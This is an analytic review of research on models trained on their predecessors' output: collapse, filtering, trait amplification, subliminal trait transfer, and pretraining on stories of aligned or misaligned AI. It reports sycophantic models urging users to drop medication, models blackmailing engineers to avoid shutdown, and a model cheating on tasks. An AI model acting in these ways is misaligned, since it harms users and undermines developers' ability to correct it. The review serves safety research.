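Drift and iterated learning can both explain a loss of variety, so testing iterated learning requires a prediction that does not also follow from drift. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, derived one from the human experiments in which languages kept reusable parts only when people had to communicate. They predicted that without pressure to communicate, the text produced by a chain of models would first become more systematic and then lose its structure.

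Guo and colleagues tested two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, starting with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, so the chains were reinitialised. They ran each condition five times with different random numbers.

Of the three methods for choosing the training text, one kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could use them. In these tests, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether the model could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

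The main measure was the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in grammatical form across pairs of sentences. It is high if sentences that describe similar relations, such as someone giving something to someone else, also use similar grammar. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, everything kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
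| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificially regular text, everything kept | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Without the quality filter, the score rose and then fell, as predicted. Accuracy on a separate test, in which a model converts unfamiliar sentences into logical notation, also rose, from 34% to 39%, and then fell to 21%. With the filter, accuracy on this test was 41% in the last generation. Results with Mistral-7B were similar.

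Guo and colleagues included the artificially regular text to test a simpler explanation for the rise, that a model's first imitation of messy, ordinary text might simply be tidier. If tidying alone caused the rise, text that was already regular should show none. They count its increase from 0.52 to 0.54 as evidence against tidying. But that is a third of the increase for ordinary text, and it is small compared with the variation between runs, since the five unfiltered runs on ordinary text ended anywhere from 0.29 to 0.33. Because the rise is what distinguishes the theory's prediction from ordinary collapse, the evidence for the theory is weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest.

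The quality filter has a much larger effect, which persisted when Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, was the judge. The final score was then 0.47. The filtered chain's score rose above 0.43, the average for three collections of human writing, and stayed there, so the filter did not simply preserve the original language.

Changes in verbs look more like the effect of a prior. The proportion of regular verb forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German, and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. Drift can explain why rare forms disappear, but explaining why regular forms replace them requires a preference for general rules.

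Guo and colleagues report that the last generation's output included "goed" and "beed". This is surprising because every model in the chain started from the same pretrained weights, which already favoured "went" and "been". This result in particular needs an independent replication.

Guo and colleagues also treat the order in which grammatical constructions disappeared as evidence for iterated learning. Rhetorical questions and similar constructions disappeared earlier than simple sentences with a subject, verb and object. But rarer constructions generally disappeared first, with a correlation of 0.73 between log frequency and survival time. Drift also predicts this pattern. The paper reports a close match to human data, with an R² of 0.94, but according to one of its captions, that number measures how well a curve fits the models' results. The paper compares the models with people using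 two slopes, −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for the human data.

One confirmed prediction appears to have the wrong sign. Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to

1 / rank^α,

where the most common word has rank 1 and α is close to 1 in natural language. A larger α means that common words take up more of the text. Guo and colleagues predicted that α would fall as rare words disappeared, and report a fall from 1.07 to 0.82, while the number of different words in use dropped from 28,412 to 14,209.

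Losing rare words should make the curve steeper. In earlier theory cited by *SynthSentry* (2026), collapse removes these words by cutting off the tail of the distribution. Taken literally, though, the paper's reported numbers imply a wider vocabulary. By a calculation not in the paper, the most common word would fall from about 13% of the text to 4%, and the number of words needed to cover half the text would rise from about 46 to about 690.

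The results for temperature support the same conclusion. A lower temperature favours common words and should raise α, but Guo and colleagues report that α ended at 0.89 with a temperature of 1 and at 0.74 with a temperature of 0.5. Medium-frequency words may have gained at the expense of the most common ones, or the fitting may contain a mistake. Either way, the lower exponent does not support the paper's explanation for it.

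### What a filter preserves

The quality filter in this experiment is a form of selection, and Riis provides a formula for its effect. If a model writes option a with probability p(a), and the filter accepts it with probability w(a), its share of the published text is

q(a) = p(a) × w(a) / V,

where V is the overall acceptance rate. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with acceptance in the place of evidence.

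If each new model learns each option's share of the published text exactly, every generation multiplies the odds between two options by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Suppose a filter accepts 51% of texts that contain one phrase and 49% of those that contain another. If the two phrases start out equally common, the odds in favour of the first are 1.5 to 1 after ten generations and 55 to 1 after a hundred. A weak filter can therefore have a strong cumulative effect on learners with no bias of their own, much as weak priors do in chains of maximisers.

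The effect of filtering depends heavily on what the filter selects for. Riis calls publication descriptive if models publish whatever fits the existing statistics of the text, and normative if the text must also meet a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty. For example, publication is normative when a program must pass its tests or a proof must be valid.

Descriptive publication can destroy structure even with unlimited data. Suppose the training text repeats 0011 endlessly. A learner that looks back only one digit finds 0 and 1 equally often after either digit, so it writes random digits and the pattern is lost in one generation. This happens because the learner cannot represent the pattern, not because of chance in the sampling. A filter that accepted only continuations of the pattern could keep it in circulation, even though no learner in the chain could produce it reliably.

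Riis compared the descriptive and normative rules for publication in a simulation with an alphabet of five symbols and 40 generations. Most of the agents published blocks of five symbols, and the rest wrote from a model that used only the previous two symbols. Riis measured how many bits of information this short-memory model lost when it predicted the blocks. Under the descriptive rule, the loss fell almost to zero because the blocks no longer contained patterns that required a longer memory. Under the normative rule, it settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64.

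In every generation of the normative run, however, 80% of the new text came from a fixed distribution that Riis had drawn independently at the start, and the run did not filter the learners' own output. The simulation therefore shows that a steady supply of outside text preserves structure, but it gives little evidence about what a filter could achieve with only the models' text to choose from.

A real filter can also reduce variety. In an illustration using Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favoured words that the model could continue from without falling back on a shorter context. The model kept its two-word contexts for longer, but its text became more repetitive. Publishing only successes also removes useful training text. A collection of finished proofs helps a later model imitate them, but it leaves out the failed attempts from which the model could learn how to search for a proof.

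### A fixed supply of human text

The two-language example can be extended to show how text from outside the chain affects biased learners. Maximisers who hear two utterances each end up speaking language 1 in 95% of generations, although their prior gives it only 60%. Suppose people have written a fixed body of text in language 2. In each generation, the learner takes both utterances from this human text with probability r, and otherwise from its predecessor. The arithmetic that follows does not come from the papers.

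A learner who uses the human text picks language 1 with probability 0.19, as does one whose predecessor speaks language 2. A learner whose predecessor speaks language 1 picks it with probability 0.99. If p is the current share of language 1, its share in the next generation is

r × 0.19 + (1 − r) × [0.99 × p + 0.19 × (1 − p)] = 0.19 + 0.8 × (1 − r) × p,

which settles at

0.19 / (1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)).

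The second column of the table gives the results. In the third column, each of a learner's two utterances comes from the human text with probability r, so a learner can receive one of each kind, as in a real training set. The last column repeats the second column's calculation for samplers.

| Share of human text, r | Language 1, maximisers | Language 1, maximisers with mixed sources | Language 1, samplers |
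|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.475 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A fixed share of human text stops the bias from building up over the generations but does not remove it. Even when all the text is human, 19% of maximisers pick language 1, because they resolve every ambiguous pair in its favour. Mixing human text with earlier models' text makes the human text less effective, because a learner who hears one utterance from each source often gets an ambiguous pair, which it resolves in the same way.

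Accumulation works differently because the human share of the text keeps shrinking, so keeping the old text slows the change but does not stop it. Suppose every learner takes its two utterances from one earlier batch of text chosen at random, and the human text is the first batch. The tenth learner picks language 1 with probability 0.44, compared with 0.85 if learners always used the latest batch. The probability reaches 0.63 for the hundredth learner and 0.75 for the thousandth, and keeps rising slowly towards 0.95.

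This is consistent with the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In linear regression, the learners' errors are as likely to go one way as the other, so a growing archive averages them out. But the maximisers' errors all favour the same language, so averaging cannot remove them. Evidence that accumulation prevents collapse therefore applies to drift, but not necessarily to a tendency that every model in the chain shares.

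The amount of human text a chain needs depends on how fast it would otherwise change. Samplers who hear ten utterances each switch languages so rarely that using the human text in 1% of generations lowers the long-run share of language 1 from 60% to about 10%. If large-scale pretraining reproduces its data as faithfully, a small share of human text may have a large effect there. It would have less effect in fine-tuning on few examples, or on examples that fit several behaviours equally well.

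All of these calculations assume that human text stays the same, but new human writing may change. Vanmassenhove cites an analysis by Kobak and colleagues, which found that words such as "delve" and "crucial" became much more common in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, after language models were released to the public. Models may have written some of those abstracts, and people who have picked up the models' habits may have written others. Developers can keep archives from before 2022, but for later events they have to use text that earlier models may have influenced.

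## Do behavioural traits grow when models train on their predecessors' output?

In most experiments where researchers planted a trait in one model and trained a line of successors on its output, the trait faded or kept roughly its original strength. The clearest exception was repeated preference training in which each model started from its predecessor's weights. Tendencies that a model had before the chain began grew more readily than planted ones. The theory of iterated learning explains much of this pattern, as long as one distinguishes the seed from the learners' prior.

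### What the theory predicts for a planted trait

By the convergence theorem, a chain of samplers converges to their shared prior. A trait that someone plants in the first model is part of the chain's starting state, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to grow. In a reinitialised chain, every learner has the same prior, so a planted trait should fade unless the original model already favours it. In a continual chain, each model inherits its predecessor's weights, so the prior changes and the theorem no longer applies.

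The earlier example of learners who estimate a number from noisy measurements shows the difference. Let the number be the strength of a trait. On average, a learner who receives m measurements ends up at

new strength = (m × previous strength + v × centre of the prior) / (m + v),

where v is again the variance of the noise divided by that of the prior. Suppose v is 1 and the planted trait starts 50 points above the original model's level. In a reinitialised chain with nine measurements per generation, 17 of those points remain after ten generations. With 100 measurements, 45 remain. In a continual chain, the centre of the prior is the previous strength, so the formula returns the previous strength and the trait stays at 50 on average, although single chains wander at random.

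Learners that only imitate should therefore lose a planted trait in a reinitialised chain and keep it in a continual one. The trait can grow steadily only if something strengthens it in every generation, such as a prior that favours it or a filter that selects for it.

### Seven traits and a loop

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, with seven traits and more than 1,000 trained models. Three of the traits were hopelessness, misanthropy and sycophancy. In one of the sycophancy examples, a user announces a plan to replace all their books with rocks, and the model calls it genius. The other four were "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "NVIDIA bear" (pessimism about the chip maker's shares) and "misalignment", which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice.

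Roe and colleagues began each run by fine-tuning an original model on a small set of model-written examples of one trait. This seeded model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. The standard version was a reinitialised chain.

To measure a trait, each model answered 12 questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points higher on the trait than the seeded model. The 15-point threshold was meant to exceed the noise in the scoring. Because scores stop at 100, the test can't detect amplification in a run whose seeded model already scores above 85.

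### Successors that imitate

In chat training, where each model imitated its predecessor's answers, whether a trait grew depended on small differences in the amount of data. With Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the lucky trait grew when the seed had 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made the trait more stable but did not make it grow. Bliss stayed at about the same level when each model learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles. The formula predicts this, because more data weaken the prior's influence.

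Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents to imitate pretraining on web text on a small scale. Each model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager who won a science competition, and wrote the rest. Only three of the traits made sense in this format. Of 270 runs, 12 met the threshold for amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, with Qwen3-32B, the trait grew when each model learned from 30 documents but not when it learned from 50.

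Growth in chat training was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated cases in which a trait had grown, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. They kept the original seeded model in one version and trained a new one on the same number of examples in the other.

| Trait | Grew again, same seeded model | Grew again, new seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
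| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, reinitialised chain | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual chain | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The last column is weaker evidence against growth than it looks, because for hopelessness and sycophancy it mostly reflects a failure to plant the trait. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples gave the seeded model a score of about 5, 16 gave about 40, and 18 gave more than 80. Because the curve is so steep, a new seeded model often failed to acquire the trait, so there was nothing to grow. The middle column is better evidence. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of its 43 successes, and the other traits grew again in only 7 of 110 attempts, even though Roe and colleagues had chosen these settings because growth had happened there before.

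When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated. The most extreme lucky models answered almost entirely in emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice such a model and few people would use it. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the amplified models used stock phrases of praise but stayed superficially fluent, and they encouraged users to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

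### Successors that learn a preference

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which represents users who always prefer the latest model. Each new model started from the latest model's weights.

For every pair of answers, this method tries to increase the margin

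β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the cycle's starting model gave it. β controls how strongly the method discourages departures from the starting model. Once a model trained to imitate its predecessor matches it, training has nothing left to correct. A model that learns from pairs of answers can always lower its training loss by widening the margin between them, so it may go past its predecessor.

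On Qwen3-4B, the lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly changed, so the evidence for reliable growth comes mainly from two of the four traits tested this way. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The models' word choice became less predictable at first, which suggests that they were not just repeating a few stock answers.

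Early in these runs, the models scored no higher for the trait than the original model. A difference too small for the 12 questions to detect was apparently enough to steer the training toward the trait. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original.

When every cycle started from the original weights, the trait mostly stayed flat. As an invented example, suppose that one cycle of training multiplies the odds of a lucky answer by 1.5, and that the original model gives such an answer 10% of the time. If each cycle starts from the previous cycle's weights, the share reaches about 87% after ten cycles. If the weights are reset each time, it stays at about 14%, because each cycle repeats the same step from the original model.

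This protection depends on each cycle's training being limited. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the preference method would give each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref × (probability under the latest model / probability under the original model)^(1/β).

Suppose a trait's odds in the latest model are R times those in the original. By a calculation not in the paper, the next model in a reinitialised chain would raise them to R^(1/β) times the original odds. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, and even at 0.4, the mildest setting, a factor of 2 would become 5.7. Their models stayed far from this limit because they were trained on each pair only once and at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). In the one exception to the flat results, which had a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the trait grew but stopped growing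 after the second cycle. Resetting the weights may therefore not be enough to prevent growth if a developer trains much harder in each cycle.

Other limits apply to all three training methods. The datasets were small, all the prompts were single questions, and the models came from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Twelve questions per trait can miss much of how a model behaves. GPT-4o-mini's scores are noisy, and for the NVIDIA bear trait it scored general caution rather than pessimism about the company, which Roe and colleagues thought too narrow to survive many cycles. They chose open-ended questions that leave room for a trait to appear, which they think made growth more likely.

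### Biases that were there before the chain

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles. These continuations became the next generation's training data, and the chain continued for ten generations. A separate classifier measured the text's political leaning.

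Before any of this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist, leaving about 5% as left-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, 53.7% were right-leaning. The right-leaning share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. So GPT-2 already produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text before the chain began, whereas Roe and colleagues deliberately introduced the traits they studied.

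Wang and colleagues also generated text deterministically, always taking the most probable next token. Like a very low temperature, this can strengthen a majority tendency even if the learning is unbiased. They describe fine-tuning GPT-2 "iteratively", which could mean a reinitialised or a continual chain, so we can't tell from their result which kind of chain is necessary for the growth.

The text also deteriorated as the bias grew, and by the tenth generation it was largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on articles by professional journalists, so its labels for incoherent text are doubtful. When Wang and colleagues added 10% of the human articles back in each generation, or kept all the earlier training data, the text stayed coherent and only about 42% of it was right-leaning in the last generation, less than at the start of the chain. In an early abstract, they reported that both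 methods reduced the bias as well as the collapse.

In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Wang and colleagues emphasise that bias growth persists even when collapse is mitigated. This claim comes from another chain, which started with 1,518 centrist articles. Adding back human articles kept the text coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. All the human articles in this chain were centrist, including those added back and those the model continued, so the model may simply have been moving towards the human text it kept receiving. The bias grew relative to the first model, but this doesn't show that a model's own output is enough to cause the growth.

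Wang and colleagues also argue that different neurons are responsible for bias and collapse. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, the weights of 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and those of 1,033 with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons. About 364 would be shared by chance if the groups were independent, so they do look unrelated. But Wang and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, which would select about 460 neurons for each group even if no neuron mattered, and a correlation doesn't show that a neuron causes bias or collapse.

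Their simulation of the theory is more useful for separating the effect of the seed from that of the prior. It replaces the language model with a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. The pretrained curve peaks at 0.67, and the fine-tuning data come from a curve that peaks at 0.5. Each generation gives extra weight to values that were probable under the previous model. With 100,000 samples per generation, sampling drift is negligible, yet the curve concentrates more and more tightly around 0.6.

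The paper does not calculate what would happen if each weight equalled the probability density that the previous model gave to the value, but the arithmetic is simple. After the first round, every generation would square its predecessor's curve, which has the same effect as generating text at a temperature of 0.5. The peak would become sharper but stay at 0.6, a compromise between the prior and the seed, so the seed would have a permanent effect. This is a continual chain, because the weights always come from the latest model. In a reinitialised version, with weights from the pretrained curve in every generation, the seed's influence would fade as the peak moved to 0.66 after ten generations and continued towards the pretrained peak at 0.67.

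Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared the two kinds of chain directly, using a bias the model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 professional biographies and then, for five generations, on biographies that the latest model had written. The model had to choose between two occupations, such as nurse and physician, for a human-written biography. For each occupation, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women. Their gap score averages the squared differences, so a higher score means a stronger gender bias. The score was 10.3 for the original model and 13.2 after training on the human biographies.

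| How the model wrote the biographies | Gap after five generations, reinitialised | Gap after five generations, continual |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the opening of a human biography | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Wrote a new one after reading three human examples | 18.9 | 13.5 |

The gap grew in both reinitialised chains, which the theory allows when a bias belongs to the prior. In the continual chain that completed human-written openings, occupations also moved further in the direction they already leaned. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

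Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continual training makes the bias grow more, but only the first row supports this. In the second row, the continual chain's gap rose to 18.8 in the second generation and then fell. Meanwhile, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. The smaller gap may therefore reflect a damaged model more than a fairer one. The reinitialised chain in the first row also fluctuated, from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in successive generations, so a difference of one or two points between the two kinds of chain means little.

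### A judge that favours long answers

Ren and colleagues, who argued that a chain is guaranteed to amplify its learners' prior, also tested preference training. They used Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, and started each round from the previous round's weights. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and another language model ranked them by helpfulness. The best and worst answers became the chosen and rejected pair.

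The answers grew longer over the rounds, ending up much longer than the starting model's and longer than those of a model trained by a standard reward-model method without this repetition. Meanwhile, GPT-4 preferred the new answers to the starting model's more and more often. When Ren and colleagues told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers remained helpful. A stronger instruction made the answers even shorter but much less helpful.

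Ren and colleagues treat this as support for their theory, but the judge's bias is a simpler explanation for at least part of the growth. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, so each round selected for length. Changing the judge's instructions changed how fast the answers grew, even though the learner's prior stayed the same. Under Riis's formula for selection, even a slight bias in the judge can add up over many rounds.

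This experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that traits faded in imitation training, where answers weren't selected. It is closer to the continual preference training of Roe and colleagues, where the latest model's answers were always preferred. But a judge of helpfulness can stop rewarding a trait once it becomes extreme, and Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users might too.

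### How well the results fit

| Training | Origin of the tendency | Weights | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers or documents | Planted | Reinitialised | Fades or persists |
| Imitating documents | Planted | Continual | No growth |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | Planted | Reinitialised | Mostly flat |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | Planted | Continual | Grows |
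| Imitating biographies | Already in the model | Reinitialised | Grows |
| Imitating biographies | Already in the model | Continual | Grows in one of two versions |
| Preferring answers that a judge ranks highly | Favoured by the judge | Continual | Grows |

Most of these results fit the distinction between seed and prior. The second row shows that carrying weights forward isn't enough to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on its own documents, without ever resetting it, and found no amplification. The formula for imitators predicts this, since a moving prior preserves a trait without strengthening it. Preference training does strengthen traits, and continual training lets those increases add up.

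Hopelessness fits the theory less well. On the simplest reading of the theory, a trait that the original model almost never shows should fade. The original models scored only 2 and 4.5 for hopelessness, yet in some reinitialised chains the score rose to between 83 and 99. Starting each model from its predecessor's weights made little difference.

These scores may measure the prompting prior, whereas a chain of fine-tuned models depends on the fine-tuning prior. Hopelessness may be rare in ordinary answers but very easy to bring out, since 18 examples were enough to make it dominant. Explaining its growth this way risks the same circularity as inferring people's priors from the end of a chain, but here the number of seed examples gives an independent measure of how easily a model learns a trait. On this explanation, sycophancy should have grown at least as often as hopelessness, because it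 needed almost the same number of examples and the original models already scored 20 to 23 for it. It grew in only 5 of 40 repetitions, compared with 20 of 30 for hopelessness in reinitialised chains.

A better explanation may be that hopeless answers easily turn into repetition. Once a model writes "I'm sorry" over and over, its successor can learn the pattern from very few examples and reproduce it almost perfectly. Repetition would then be like the hypotheses that no later learner abandons. The learners' prior would favour repetition, and the chain would reach it through hopeless answers. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to remove repetitive answers from the training data and see whether hopelessness still grows.

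### Traits passed through unrelated data

All of these experiments used text in which the trait could appear openly. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. In the paper's best-known example, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and another model trained on these numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

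The effect depended on the two models sharing an initialisation, meaning that both had started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain this condition. Suppose that the first model, the teacher, acquired its trait through a small change Δ to the shared weights. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by approximately JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. In the simplest case, the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights then move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

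Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts are about, as long as the steps are small. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would respond to those weights differently, and the guarantee would disappear.

The result describes a student that moves towards its teacher without going past it, but gives little information about how far the student moves. The later chat experiments by Roe and colleagues meet the condition of a shared starting point, because every model in a chain descended from the same original weights. Most traits in these experiments still faded or stayed level, so a shared starting point doesn't make a trait build up over generations.

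The need for a shared initialisation limits which successors could inherit traits this way. A model pretrained from new random weights doesn't share an initialisation with the models whose text is on the web, and a rival company's model doesn't share one with the model whose answers it copies. Inheritance is more plausible within post-training, where a developer may use one fine-tuned version of a model to write data for another. Removing every passage that mentions an unwanted trait wouldn't reliably block it there, so the developer would also need to know which model wrote the data.

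## When people write about AI: human authors as links in the chain

Text about AI systems can change how a newly trained model behaves. The main experiment on this question measured how often a model made misaligned choices, meaning choices that go against what the developers intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut this rate from 45% to 9% before post-training. After post-training, the rate was 13%, compared with 35% for a model trained without those documents. The experiment covered one generation and tested only the step from text to model. Whether such an effect builds up over several generations also depends on how people's writing responds to what models do.

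### A description instead of a sample

In the chains that Roe and colleagues built, each model learned from its predecessor's own answers. A model that trains on a news story or a user's complaint learns instead from a person's account of those answers. The chain then runs

conduct → human account → training text → disposition.

Training a model to imitate flattering answers makes it more likely to flatter. A model trained on a complaint about flattery gets better at writing complaints, but it may also learn that AI systems flatter people, or that people dislike it. When the model later answers users as an AI assistant, the first lesson would push it to flatter more and the second to flatter less. In standard iterated learning, more examples of a behaviour make a learner more likely to adopt it, whereas more descriptions of a behaviour could make adoption either more or less likely.

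A description can also convey much more than a sample of the same length. A learner might need hundreds of transcripts to infer what the sentence "The model lies when someone threatens to shut it down" states directly. If the sentence exaggerates, a model that trains on it has no transcripts to check it against. Exaggeration is a real possibility, since descriptions of imaginary aliens became simpler and more categorical as people passed them along the chains run by Martin and colleagues.

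Some writing about AI is not based on how any model behaved. Novelists and screenwriters invented murderous computers decades before anyone built a language model, and their stories add people's expectations of AI to the training text.

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that several companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) covers Anthropic's later explanation that the behaviour came mainly from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The article contains a report of blackmail, the word "evil", a theory about science fiction and an account of attempts to correct the problem. It is hard to predict which of these will affect the behaviour of a future model trained on it.

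### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively. They replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, by repeating other documents. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions and choosing well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

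The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect generalised.

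Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Every model then went through the same post-training of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
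| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 15% |

Good examples had the clearest effect. They also lowered the rate before post-training from 40% to 6% on the questions without matching documents. Bad examples added throughout made no difference on those questions.

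The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary text is close to guessing. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Because Tice and colleagues presented every question with its options in both orders, this tendency pushes a score towards 50% and could explain part of the gap between 45% and 31%.

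A comparison between prompts is more suggestive. After post-training, telling the model trained on ordinary text that it was an AI assistant raised its misaligned choices from 35% to 41%. The same prompt left the filtered model at 31%. Ordinary text may have taught the model to associate AI with bad conduct, although a stronger preference for one position could have the same effect.

The effect of bad examples depended on when they were added. Most surprisingly, the model given them throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. Adding similar documents late left the rate of misaligned choices about 10 points higher than with ordinary text.

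Tice and colleagues did not test a loop in which people write about a finished model and its successors train on that writing. Other language models wrote the synthetic documents to match the test questions, not to describe anything an earlier model had done. The documents were also much more concentrated than writing on the web, with about 2,800 of each kind for every question they covered. Training on fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped far less. The researchers trained each model only once, and a choice between two written options is a simplified measure of how a model would act.

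### The objection that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 describes an advanced AI that develops goals its makers did not intend. Some readers replied that publishing such stories could help bring that outcome about. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's values and that post-training matters much more. The essay predates the results of Tice and colleagues.

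The essay's main evidence is how current models behave. Claude 4 mostly acted like the helpful assistant its developer had trained it to be, not like a film robot. Even its unwanted habits, such as sycophancy, seemed to come from what post-training had rewarded. The essay also predicts that the balance will shift further as developers devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This prediction assumes that a stage's influence on values grows with its share of computing power, which the essay acknowledges is unproven.

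The essay also discusses an experiment at Anthropic by Hu and colleagues, who trained a model on invented documents describing how Claude cheats on tasks. The model then cheated more, but the tendency dropped sharply after any post-training that addressed its behaviour.

Tice and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this objection, because a 22-point benefit from good examples survived post-training. But their post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety data mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by an AI. It therefore did little to counteract the documents' effects.

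OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples. They followed this with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. In most tests of conversation, models trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as models trained on neither. In tests where the model acted on its own, the average results did not differ significantly.

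This strongly supports the AI Futures Project, since the effect mostly vanished outside the original questions even though no safety training counteracted it. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If so, what people write about an AI's conduct could matter less than whether they discuss it at all.

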